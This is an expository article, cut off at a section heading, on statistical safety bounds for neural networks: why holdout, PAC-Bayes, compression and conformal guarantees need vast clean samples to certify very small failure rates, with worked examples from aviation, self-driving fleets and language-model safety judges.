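# When statistical safety bounds for neural systems become too loose to use

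## What the guarantees promise and how many samples a small failure rate needs

A statistical safety bound is an upper limit on how often a system will fail, calculated from a finite sample of cases. Engineers use such bounds for neural networks because other guarantees are scarce. A large network has billions of numerical weights, follows rules that nobody wrote down, and has too many possible inputs to check them all. Testers can instead run the network on many cases, count the failures and calculate a bound. This works well when one failure in a hundred cases is tolerable. It becomes difficult when the tolerable rate is one in a million or one in a billion, because the sample has to grow about as fast as the rate shrinks.

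### Violation probability, target rate and confidence

Suppose a network lands a delivery drone. A case is one landing, with its wind, light and payload, and a violation is a touchdown outside the pad. The *violation probability*, V, is the true chance that the system fails its safety requirement on a new case drawn from a stated distribution. Nobody observes V directly. The *target rate*, ε, is the largest V that the operator will accept.

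A tester draws n cases, counts k violations and infers that V is at most ε. The sample may have been a lucky one, so the inference needs a second probability: β is the chance, over the draw of the sample, that the stated guarantee is false, and 1−β is the *confidence*. The guarantee then has the form

P(V > ε) ≤ β,

where P refers to all the samples that the tester might have drawn. Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, with β behind the "probably" and ε behind the "approximately". With ε = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, one landing in a thousand may miss the pad, and one testing campaign in twenty may end in a false certificate.

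All of this assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no case influences another and that all of them, including the future cases the guarantee covers, come from the same distribution. A thousand drone landings on one calm afternoon don't meet this assumption because they share the same weather. Neither do a thousand landings in Arizona if the drones will fly in Norway. Every sample size below relies on this assumption and is in that respect a best case.

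### Three families of bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds are computed from the training data, so the developer need not set any data aside for testing. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over possible network weights, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The bound limits the average violation probability of networks drawn at random from the posterior. It starts from the failure rate on the training data and adds a penalty for reusing that data. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the posterior lies from the prior.

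*Conformal prediction* converts a trained model's output into a set of answers. The model scores how badly each possible answer fits the case. The user sets a threshold based on how high correct answers usually score in a held-out *calibration set*. For a new case, the method returns all the answers that score below the threshold. A violation occurs when this set leaves out the correct answer. The basic guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter *calibration-conditional* guarantee holds for the calibration set in hand, with confidence 1−β.

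*Scenario optimization* designs a system and certifies it in one step. The designer starts with adjustable parameters, an objective to minimise and n sampled cases, called scenarios. Each scenario becomes a constraint, and a solver finds the design with the lowest objective value that satisfies them all. The certificate gives an upper bound on the chance that this design violates the requirement on a new case. For a given n, the guarantee weakens as the number of adjustable parameters grows.

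A *holdout bound* is a simpler guarantee that serves as a baseline for the others. It is an exact upper limit on the violation probability V, computed from the number of violations when a finished system is run on fresh cases. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compare the holdout, conformal and scenario guarantees and write all three as P(V > ε) ≤ β. They recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions.

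### Two kinds of vacuous bound

A bound that is valid but useless is usually called *vacuous*. The certified failure rate may be far above the target. For example, a run of 300 landings without a failure supports the claim that fewer than one landing in a hundred fails, but that doesn't help if the target is one in a million. A PAC-Bayes bound can even exceed 1, which rules out nothing because no probability is greater than 1.

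A bound is also vacuous when only a trivial output meets the target. A diagnostic system that lists every known disease for every case never omits the right one, and a chatbot that refuses all requests never gives dangerous instructions. Both could be certified for any ε, but neither would be useful.

The effect of too little data depends on what the method holds fixed. In the holdout method, as Dietrich and colleagues set it out, the user supplies the test cases and β, and the method calculates ε, so too little data produces a large ε. In conformal prediction, the user supplies ε and gets back a set of answers, so too little data produces a large set, and below a certain sample size an infinite one. A headline such as "guaranteed error rate of 0.1%" may therefore be accurate even when the system is no longer informative, so readers need to check the output as well as the error rate.

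### The target rates that engineers name

Published sources name failure rates that differ by many orders of magnitude. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) cites default rates below 10⁻³ for financial institutions, failure probabilities below 10⁻⁴ for critical structures, and a maximum acceptable probability of about 10⁻⁴ that a power grid fails to meet demand. *Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) gives 10⁻⁵ for ultra-reliable 5G networks and reports that designers of bridges and aircraft controls sometimes need 10⁻⁹.

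The two papers differ by about a factor of ten on finance and on power, partly because they count different events. Blanchet and colleagues use 10⁻⁴ for the default rate of an investment-grade portfolio. Their figure for power concerns reserves. The European Union wants enough reserves to cover any disturbance expected at least once in 20 years, and since operators buy reserves by the hour, that works out to less than one hour in 100,000.

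The best-known example of a very low required failure rate comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that civil transport aircraft were required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, though the official figure left out software faults. It also mentions a processor for urban trains that must fail with a probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. Littlewood and Strigini defend the aircraft figure by calculating that, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and the system in question is one of many on board.

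A failure rate must be stated per unit, such as per mission or per input. In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that reads ten inputs per second and whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The program handles 360,000 inputs per mission, so the permitted failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Counting inputs instead of missions gives the tester far more cases per hour but lowers the permitted failure rate by the same factor, so the required testing time does not change.

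### The holdout bound and the table of sample sizes

Take a finished system and n fresh cases that played no part in building it. If the system's violation probability is p, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k or fewer is

B(k; n, p) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) pʲ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

This chance falls as p rises. The holdout bound is the largest p for which the chance is still at least β. The tester rules out any larger p because it would make a count as low as k too improbable. The bound is wrong only when the true V is among the values ruled out. That requires a count so low that, under V, the chance of one that low or lower is below β, and such counts occur with a total probability of at most β. The argument uses no large-sample approximation and requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, so the same test results give the same bound for a system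 of any size.

The best possible result is k = 0. The sum then has a single term, (1−p)ⁿ, and the tester can certify ε as soon as

(1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β, or n ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)) ≈ ln(1/β)/ε.

For β = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so n cases without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most about 3/n. The smallest n that meets the condition is the *sample-size floor*.

| Target rate ε | Clean cases needed at β = 0.05 | Clean cases needed at β = 10⁻⁹ |
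|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 2,062 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 20,713 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 207,223 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | about 2.1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3.0 million | about 20.7 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 20.7 billion |

Each tenfold cut in ε, moving down a column, requires ten times as many cases. Cutting β, moving across a row, adds far fewer because the number of cases depends only on β's logarithm. Going from β = 0.05 to β = 10⁻⁹ makes a false certificate 50 million times less likely but takes only about seven times as many cases. A team that can run the test at all can usually run enough cases to be very sure of its result, so papers commonly use β = 10⁻⁹ but not ε = 10⁻⁹.

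Demanding higher confidence makes safe systems more likely to fail the test. At the minimum n, a system with true violation probability p shows no violations, and so passes, with probability about β^(p/ε). A system ten times safer than the target passes 74% of the time at β = 0.05, but only 13% of the time at β = 10⁻⁹. Even at β = 0.05, a system twice as safe as the target passes only 22% of the time. In practice, a tester will want a larger sample and a test that allows some violations.

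Each violation found in testing raises the failure rate that a given number of cases can certify. With no violations, 2,995 cases certify a rate of 10⁻³ at β = 0.05. With one violation, the certified rate rises to 1.6 × 10⁻³, with two to 2.1 × 10⁻³ and with ten to 5.7 × 10⁻³. To certify 10⁻³ despite the violations, the tester needs about 4,740 cases with one violation, 6,290 with two and 17,000 with ten. The first violation has a smaller relative effect at high confidence, raising the certified rate by about 16% at β = 10⁻⁹, compared with 58% at β = 0.05.

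Once violations occur, more data lower the bound towards the true violation rate but not below it, so more testing cannot certify a rate of 10⁻³ for a system that fails four times in a thousand. Dietrich and colleagues tested an estimate of where a chaotic oscillator could end up, counting a violation whenever a new trajectory fell outside the estimated region. The holdout bound averaged 0.0226 with 1,500 fresh trajectories and 0.0073, about a third as much, with 15,000.

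The binomial argument requires fresh test cases. If the developer looks at a failure, retrains the network and runs the same cases again, those cases have become training data and the argument no longer applies. Strictly, each repair produces a new system, so the count of test cases restarts at zero. The argument also assumes that n does not depend on the results, so a tester who keeps adding cases until the bound looks good invalidates the bound.

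### Why no assumption-free method can go below the floor

A cleverer method cannot get a tighter bound on the failure rate from the same clean record, as a short argument with two systems shows.

Suppose system A never fails, and system B behaves exactly like A except on a small set of inputs, with probability ε′ slightly above ε, where it always fails. With probability (1−ε′)ⁿ, none of n sampled cases falls in that set, and the two systems produce identical records. A method that uses only the record and certifies A at rate ε after n clean cases will then also certify B, falsely. A valid method may issue a false certificate with probability at most β, so (1−ε′)ⁿ ≤ β must hold for every ε′ above ε. Letting ε′ shrink to ε gives (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β, which is the condition that the holdout bound already meets. No method that uses only the record can therefore certify a system after fewer clean cases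 than the holdout bound needs.

Randomising the decision to certify does not help much. If a method certifies a clean record only with probability q, validity requires q(1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β. With 300 clean cases, a target of 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, q must be less than 7%. The method would then reject a perfect system more than nine times in ten, and the few certificates it issued would depend more on the random draw than on the evidence.

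The proof also covers a network fitted to the same n cases, as long as prior knowledge doesn't rule out a region of inputs that the sample missed and where the fitted network fails. In that version, A and B are the same training procedure in two environments, the second of which contains the missed region. The proof does not cover a system that cannot fail by construction, like the diagnostic system that lists every disease. With fewer cases than the floor, a valid method that uses only the sample therefore has to accept one of the two kinds of vacuity: it either certifies a larger failure rate or falls back on an output that is safe without any evidence.

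Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study a common shortcut that ignores the limit. It replaces the true violation probability with the share of violations in the sample and then optimises. If a design's true violation probability is above the target but below 1/n, the sample contains on average less than one violation, and the shortcut is liable to score the design as perfectly safe. In their transport example with 1,000 observations, the chosen designs fell well short of every target stricter than 10⁻², and tightening the target never produced a design with a true violation probability below 10⁻³. The problem is worse than in plain testing because the optimiser searches for low-cost designs and will find those whose failures happen to be missing from the sample.

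Many methods need more cases than the floor. For ε = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, Choi and colleagues quote a standard scenario formula that requires 7,992 constraints even when the designer has a single parameter to set. Most of that excess arises because the formula simplifies the exact binomial condition. For one parameter and no discarded scenarios, the exact condition is again (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β, which gives 2,995. Additional parameters do increase the number of samples needed, as does the KL penalty in PAC-Bayes. A method can get below the floor only by using something besides the sample, such as an assumption about how quickly extreme cases become rarer.

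### Early work on ultra-reliable systems

Engineers faced this minimum sample size long before neural networks were used in safety-critical products. The two 1993 papers examined it for ordinary software, when aircraft makers were giving computers more and more control.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer may believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. They preferred a Bayesian treatment, in which the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it. With a particular prior that represents complete ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the program has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. To put the median time to failure at 10⁹ hours, the observer has to watch the program run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. The classical holdout calculation requires three billion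 hours to certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. The two calculations support different statements, but their results differ by only a small factor, as Littlewood and Strigini said they generally would.

A Bayesian observer could try to get around this result by starting from a stronger prior. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but will test for only 10³. The observer can reach that figure only by essentially believing it before the test, so the test adds almost nothing. Such a belief could come from the development method's good record, but if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started from ignorance should expect the next success with probability (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, far above 10⁻⁹. The belief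 could also come from formal proof, but a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini judge that combining the different kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

They also showed that debugging improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In test data from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and removing one increases the mean time to failure only a little. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

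Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One unit would take over a million years on average to produce its first failure, and 10,000 units running in parallel would take 114 years. A single failure is also too little evidence for a sound statistical decision. In their example, three failures keep the probability of each kind of wrong verdict to 5% or less, but the 10,000 units would then have to run for 342 years.

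They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in real use, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the same requirement takes 1.32 years of testing. At one input a month, it takes 16 days. A flight-control computer gains nothing from this, because it reads ten inputs a second, as fast as they can be tested. The exception still matters because the requirement sets a minimum number of cases, and some cases take little time to test.

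Butler and Finelli discussed a second possible solution, redundancy, at greater length. If three programs written by separate teams each fail once in 10,000 hours, and if they fail independently, then two of them fail together only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Modest reliabilities that can be tested would then combine into an extreme one. This calculation depends on independence, but a year of testing without a joint failure shows only that joint failures happen less often than about once in 10⁴ hours. Discovering that the true joint rate was 10⁻⁷ per hour would take more than 1,000 years of testing. Checking the independence assumption therefore requires the long testing that redundancy was supposed to replace. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures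 were independent. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several imperfect safeguards on a neural network is also assuming independence.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a case and each death as a violation. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This follows from (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β with ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and β = 0.05. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400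 years for the same hundred cars.

The fleets have since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets. That is a 95% reduction, which implies that Waymo had about three such crashes. Three violations in 271.3 million miles give a holdout bound of about 0.03 per million miles at β = 0.05, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. The evidence for this kind of crash is therefore strong, if miles driven in different years, in different cities and with different software versions can be treated as draws from one distribution.

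For deaths alone, even 271.3 million miles without one would certify only a rate of at most 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used. Quartz (2026), drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, also noted that the worst crashes are so rare that their counts in Waymo's data stay small. To certify a death rate one-tenth of the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a death.

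## PAC-Bayes bounds for trained networks

A network cannot learn from cases held back for a holdout bound. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this loss by reusing the training data, but they add a penalty for doing so. The penalty can be tolerable when the target violation rate is a few per cent, but it is far too large when the target is one in a million. Most of the networks below are classifiers, for which a violation is a wrong label.

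### Prior, posterior and randomised predictor

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, while PAC-Bayes training produces a distribution, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. Together, these distributions form the posterior, Q. The prior, Q₀, is a distribution of the same kind, centred, for example, on the random initial weights. Although the terms come from Bayesian statistics, this prior need not express anyone's beliefs. It is a reference point, and choosing it badly makes the bound loose but not false.

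The guarantee covers a *randomised predictor*, which draws a new set of weights from the posterior Q for every prediction. Its violation probability, L(Q), is an average over all the networks it might draw. If L(Q) is 10⁻³, every network may fail once in a thousand cases, or one network in a thousand may fail every time while the rest never fail. A developer who draws a single network and ships it knows only that there is at most a one in ten chance that its violation probability is at least ten times L(Q). The standard guarantee does not cover the network at the centre of the posterior, which most developers would prefer to ship.

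The KL divergence between Q and Q₀ is a sum over the weights. If prior and posterior have the same standard deviation σ, a weight whose mean has moved a distance d contributes d²/(2σ²). A million weights that each move by a tenth of a standard deviation contribute 5,000 in total.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Let L̂(Q) be the empirical risk, meaning the randomised predictor's average failure rate on the n training cases. The bound that most recent work starts from, due to Langford and Seeger in 2001 and sharpened by Maurer in 2004, states that with confidence 1−β, for all posteriors at once,

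kl(L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/β)) / n.

The small kl measures how far apart two failure rates are: kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)). The certified rate, computed numerically, is the largest p for which kl(L̂(Q)‖p) is at most K.

The proof starts with one fixed network, for which Maurer showed that exp(n·kl) is at most 2√n on average over possible samples. The developer fixed the prior Q₀ before drawing the sample, so the same limit holds on average over networks drawn from Q₀. By Markov's inequality, the average over Q₀ is then below 2√n/β for all but a fraction β of samples. The proof moves from the prior to the posterior Q using the fact that, for any quantity X, the average of X under Q is at most KL(Q‖Q₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(X) under Q₀. This inequality holds for every Q, so the developer may choose Q after looking at the data. Setting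 X = n·kl and using the convexity of kl gives the bound.

When the randomised predictor makes no errors on the training data, kl(0‖p) equals −ln(1−p) and the bound becomes

L(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−K),

which is almost exactly K when K is small. Certifying a rate ε then takes about (KL + ln(2√n/β))/ε cases. The table gives the results for β = 0.025 and no errors.

| KL divergence | Rate certified with 60,000 cases | Cases needed for 10⁻³ | Cases needed for 10⁻⁶ |
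|---|---|---|---|
| (holdout bound) | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,700 | 3.7 million |
| 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,900 | 12.6 million |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 19,300 | 22.9 million |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 110,000 | 114 million |
| 500 | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 511,000 | 514 million |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 1.01 million | 1.01 billion |

A KL divergence of zero means the network has learned nothing from the data, so the second row describes a predictor that was already perfect before training. Even for this predictor, the PAC-Bayes bound is looser than a holdout bound on the same number of fresh cases.

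### Where the looseness comes from

The KL term adds by far the most to the number of cases required. Each unit of KL adds 1/ε cases, where ε is the target error rate, so it adds a hundred cases at a target of 1% and a million at 10⁻⁶. Trained networks have KL divergences in the thousands unless the developer takes special measures. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) reports a KL divergence of 0.104 per training case, or about 6,200 in total, for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. At that value, certifying an error rate of 10⁻⁶ would take over six billion digits classified without an error.

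The logarithmic term, ln(2√n/β), replaces the ln(1/β) in the holdout bound. This makes the bound 2.7 times looser at 60,000 cases and 3.4 times looser at the sample size needed for 10⁻⁶. Whether the extra ln(2√n) is necessary has been an open question since 2002. Most PAC-Bayes bounds follow from one general theorem, and *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) proved that none of those bounds can fall below the value obtained by deleting the extra term. With no errors, even this ideal version needs about (KL + ln(1/β))/ε cases, which is the sample-size floor plus KL/ε, so a better formula of this type cannot remove the KL/ε term.

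Some papers loosen the bound by replacing the kl inequality with one that can be solved on paper. The oldest replacement uses Pinsker's inequality and gives L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(K/2). With 60,000 cases, no errors and zero KL, it certifies 0.9%, which is 55 times the exact value. Because of the square root, each tenfold cut in the target requires about a hundred times as many cases, and certifying 10⁻⁶ would take about ten trillion. A refined version, (√(L̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))², equals 2K when there are no errors. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K), which equals K when there are no errors and is almost as tight as the exact bound at low failure rates. Pinsker's version is tighter than the refined one only when the failure rate exceeds a quarter.

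A developer can avoid this loss by solving the kl inequality numerically, as both papers do for their final certificates. They use the closed forms mainly as training objectives, and the choice of objective matters less after adjustment and tuning. García-Pérez and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with three objectives and obtained certificates of 42.5%, 35.6% and 33.5%. All three reached 31.5% after they changed the objectives to target classification errors and tuned the weight on the KL term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported 31.55% for a network of the same design five years earlier.

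Randomising the weights also causes errors, and no certificate can be lower than L̂(Q). The randomised convolutional network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues misclassified 5.1% of the MNIST test images, compared with 2.6% for the network at the centre of its posterior and 0.9% for an ordinarily trained network. A developer can reduce these errors by letting the posterior fit the data more closely, but this raises the KL divergence. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the weight on the KL term in training, the error on the training data fell from 5.4% to 3.3%, but the KL divergence doubled and the certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

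Finally, nobody can compute L̂(Q) exactly, because it averages over infinitely many networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues drew 150,000 networks from the posterior and added a second bound to cover the sampling error, with its own failure probability of 0.01. Even if none of the sampled networks made an error, the upper bound on L̂(Q) would be ln(2/0.01)/150,000, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. With zero KL and 60,000 cases, that raises the certificate from 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. To get the bound on L̂(Q) below 10⁻⁶, the developer would have to sample more than 5.3 million networks. This loss is the easiest to reduce, because doing so takes more computing time but no more data.

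Choosing among several training runs also loosens the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that picking the best of many settings adds only the logarithm of their number to the numerator of K, which is negligible for certificates of a few per cent. For 600 runs the logarithm is 6.4. But at a target of 10⁻⁶, this adds 6.4 million cases, more than the whole holdout test would need.

### Certificates for image classifiers

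The two papers also certified networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives four of their results, which show how the choice of prior changes the outcome. The errors listed are the randomised predictor's errors on the data used for the bound.

| Network | Data used to choose the prior | Errors | KL/n | Certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | none | 5.4% | 0.104 | 21.7% |
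| MNIST, 4 layers (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | half | 1.3% | 0.0001 | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers (García-Pérez and colleagues) | none | 58.7% | 0.051 | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 70% | 15.5% | 0.0003 | 16.7% |

A certified error bound of 73.8% counts as non-vacuous in this literature because guessing among ten classes fails 90% of the time. The certified network has fewer than 10,000 weights. When García-Pérez and colleagues tried larger networks, the bounds became vacuous and the KL divergence between posterior and prior fell to zero. Moving away from the prior raised the penalty by more than it reduced the error, so the optimiser left the weights where they started.

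The abstract of their paper describes these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. This is incorrect as stated, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already certified 16.7%. The body of the paper qualifies the claim by noting that the earlier, deeper networks give vacuous bounds if the prior does not depend on data. It does not discuss the compression-based bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. The claim therefore applies at most to networks with Gaussian weights and a prior chosen without data.

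The best figure in the table, 1.55%, is about 15 times the default rate of 10⁻³ that financial institutions accept, and that rate is among the loosest engineering targets. MNIST is also an unusually easy task.

### Data-dependent priors

The low certificates in the table come from *data-dependent priors*. The developer splits the training data, trains an ordinary network on one part, and centres the prior on the result. The bound remains valid as long as the developer computes its empirical risk only on the other part, even if the posterior is trained on all the data. Because the prior is already centred on a good network, the posterior can stay close to it, which makes the KL divergence very small.

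García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, learning the prior from part of the data amounts to a more complicated train-test split. If the posterior barely differs from the prior, the network has been trained on the first part of the data and tested on the second. The test errors largely support this objection. On CIFAR-10, the 15-layer network at the centre of the prior was wrong on 14.9% of test images and the final randomised predictor on 14.75%. On MNIST, both were wrong on 1.04%.

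If the prior's network made errors on the held-back images at the same rate as on the test images, an ordinary holdout bound at β = 0.025 would be tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound in both cases, at about 1.2% instead of 1.55% for MNIST and 15.5% instead of 16.7% for CIFAR-10. The holdout bound would also cover a single network with fixed rather than random weights.

In some of the experiments the posterior improved on the prior, but the runs that gained most from PAC-Bayes training did not have the tightest certificates. Under one training objective, a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior learned from half the data improved from 25.2% to 23.1% test error. Its KL divergence was higher as a result, and its certificate was 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for an objective that left the posterior close to the prior.

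### Very small data sets

PAC-Bayes should be most competitive when data are so scarce that setting some aside does real harm. Foong and colleagues tested this with datasets of 30 and 60 points. They generated simple two-class classification problems with one input variable, and used 80,000 of them to train a system that produces priors, posteriors and predictions. They optimised a separate version for each kind of bound so that they could compare every method at its best. They compared the average bounds on 1,024 new problems, with β = 0.1.

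The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the data for the prior, were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a common simplified test-set bound. The exact binomial holdout bound was tighter than both, and it was tightest with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing. In one example with 30 data points, the PAC-Bayes bound was 22%, the Chernoff bound 24% and the exact binomial bound 20%.

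PAC-Bayes did produce better predictors. In that example, the PAC-Bayes predictor had a true failure rate of 4.5%, compared with 8.7% for the one trained for the test-set bound, and the averages differed by a similar factor. A developer with very little data may therefore get a safer system from PAC-Bayes but a better certificate from a holdout test. Neither certificate would be of much use for safety, because the lowest failure rate that 30 fresh cases can certify, even without an error, is 7.4% at β = 0.1.

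### Compression bounds for language models

A language model has billions of weights, so a Gaussian posterior over all of them would have a huge KL divergence from the prior. Researchers instead use a prior that favors models with short descriptions. They write the model as a string of bits and give it a prior probability of roughly 2 to the power of minus its length. The posterior puts all its probability on the trained model, so the guarantee applies to the model actually in use. The KL divergence is then about 0.69 times the number of bits, plus a small overhead for encoding the length.

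The description can leave out everything the developer fixed before seeing the certification data. If the developer makes a small adjustment to a public model, the description only needs to cover the adjustment. This works only if the public model's training data did not include the certification data, which users of popular benchmarks have to check.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied the method to judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They adapted five existing safety judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to four sets of labelled answers. LoRA, a standard way to adapt a language model, trains a small set of additional weights. On the largest data set, describing those weights still took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and all the LoRA certificates were vacuous.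 Lamb and colleagues therefore trained only a few numbers per layer, rounded them to two or four bits each, and used one scaling factor for the whole model. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest such adjustment took 80 bits to describe.

The next table lists their tightest certificate on each data set at β = 0.05. The last column shows what the same formula gives for an 80-bit adjustment that makes no errors.

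| Data set | Labelled cases | Certified error | Test error | Certificate with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8% | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 0.25% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 0.024% |

On the small data sets, the description length alone keeps the certificate above 5%. On BeaverTails, the bound is nearly tight, and the certificate is high because the judge misclassifies about one answer in six, so improving the bound further would hardly lower it. Certifying an error rate of 10⁻⁶ with an 80-bit adjustment would require the judge to classify about 75 million answers without a mistake.

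The certified error also counts harmful answers that the judge passes together with harmless ones that it blocks, although the two have very different consequences for safety. The short descriptions also reduce accuracy. On BeaverTails, the compressed judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges that had no useful certificate. Changing the monitored model or its system prompt can shift the judge's inputs outside the distribution that the certificate covers.

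Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with validation bounds, a slightly simplified form of the holdout bound. The certificates were tighter when the tester held out only a tiny share of the data. The validation bounds became tighter at around 10% held out on the two small data sets and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three percentage points of each other. The main advantage of the certificates is therefore that a developer with few labelled cases can use all of them for training.

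In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certified language models that learn by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. They used a 4-billion-weight model and between 438,908 and 2,544,390 problems in each of four areas, which were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Such a model picks its words partly at random, so its success on a given problem varies between attempts. Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers behind each choice as part of the case, which makes the answer a fixed function of the problem and those numbers.

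The method trains a large adjustment to the original model by reinforcement learning, trains a much smaller one to imitate it, and rounds the smaller one's parameters to five possible values. The small version kept 84–97% of the large one's performance and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. The certified success rates were 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured ones and 9 to 51 points above those of the original model. This is good evidence that the model learned something in training that carries over to new problems.

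The gap of at least 6 points also means that none of these certificates could show a failure rate below 6%, even for a model that solved every problem. Part of the gap comes from the bound Zhu and colleagues used, a square-root formula like Pinsker's, which added 7 to 8 points in three of the four areas. For a model that never failed, the kl form with the same description length would add about one point. They also estimated the success rate on a random subset of 4,096 problems, which adds 2.2 points however well the model does. Both the square-root formula and the subset can be avoided, but the remaining point is still ten times a target of 10⁻³.

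These methods certify only models that somebody has compressed or otherwise simplified. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) extends them to ordinary networks using a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and has its own certificate. The network's failure rate is at most the surrogate's failure rate plus the rate at which the two give different answers. The developer measures this disagreement on fresh cases, which are cheaper to collect because they need no labels.

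This approach lets the developer train the network in any way and keeps its full accuracy. For very low targets, however, it requires two guarantees at the level of the target. The surrogate needs a certificate close to 10⁻⁶, with all the drawbacks described above. Bounding the disagreement rate requires the same minimum sample size as bounding any other failure rate, so at β = 0.05 the two models would have to agree on about three million fresh cases in a row.

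## Conformal prediction at very small error rates

Conformal prediction takes the trained network as given and fits only one number, a threshold, to a held-out calibration set. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, it has no penalty that grows as training moves the network's weights away from the prior, so the guarantee is the same for a network of any size. At very small ε, however, the threshold depends on the few most extreme cases in the calibration set, and below a certain ε the set is too small to give a finite threshold.

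### How split conformal prediction works

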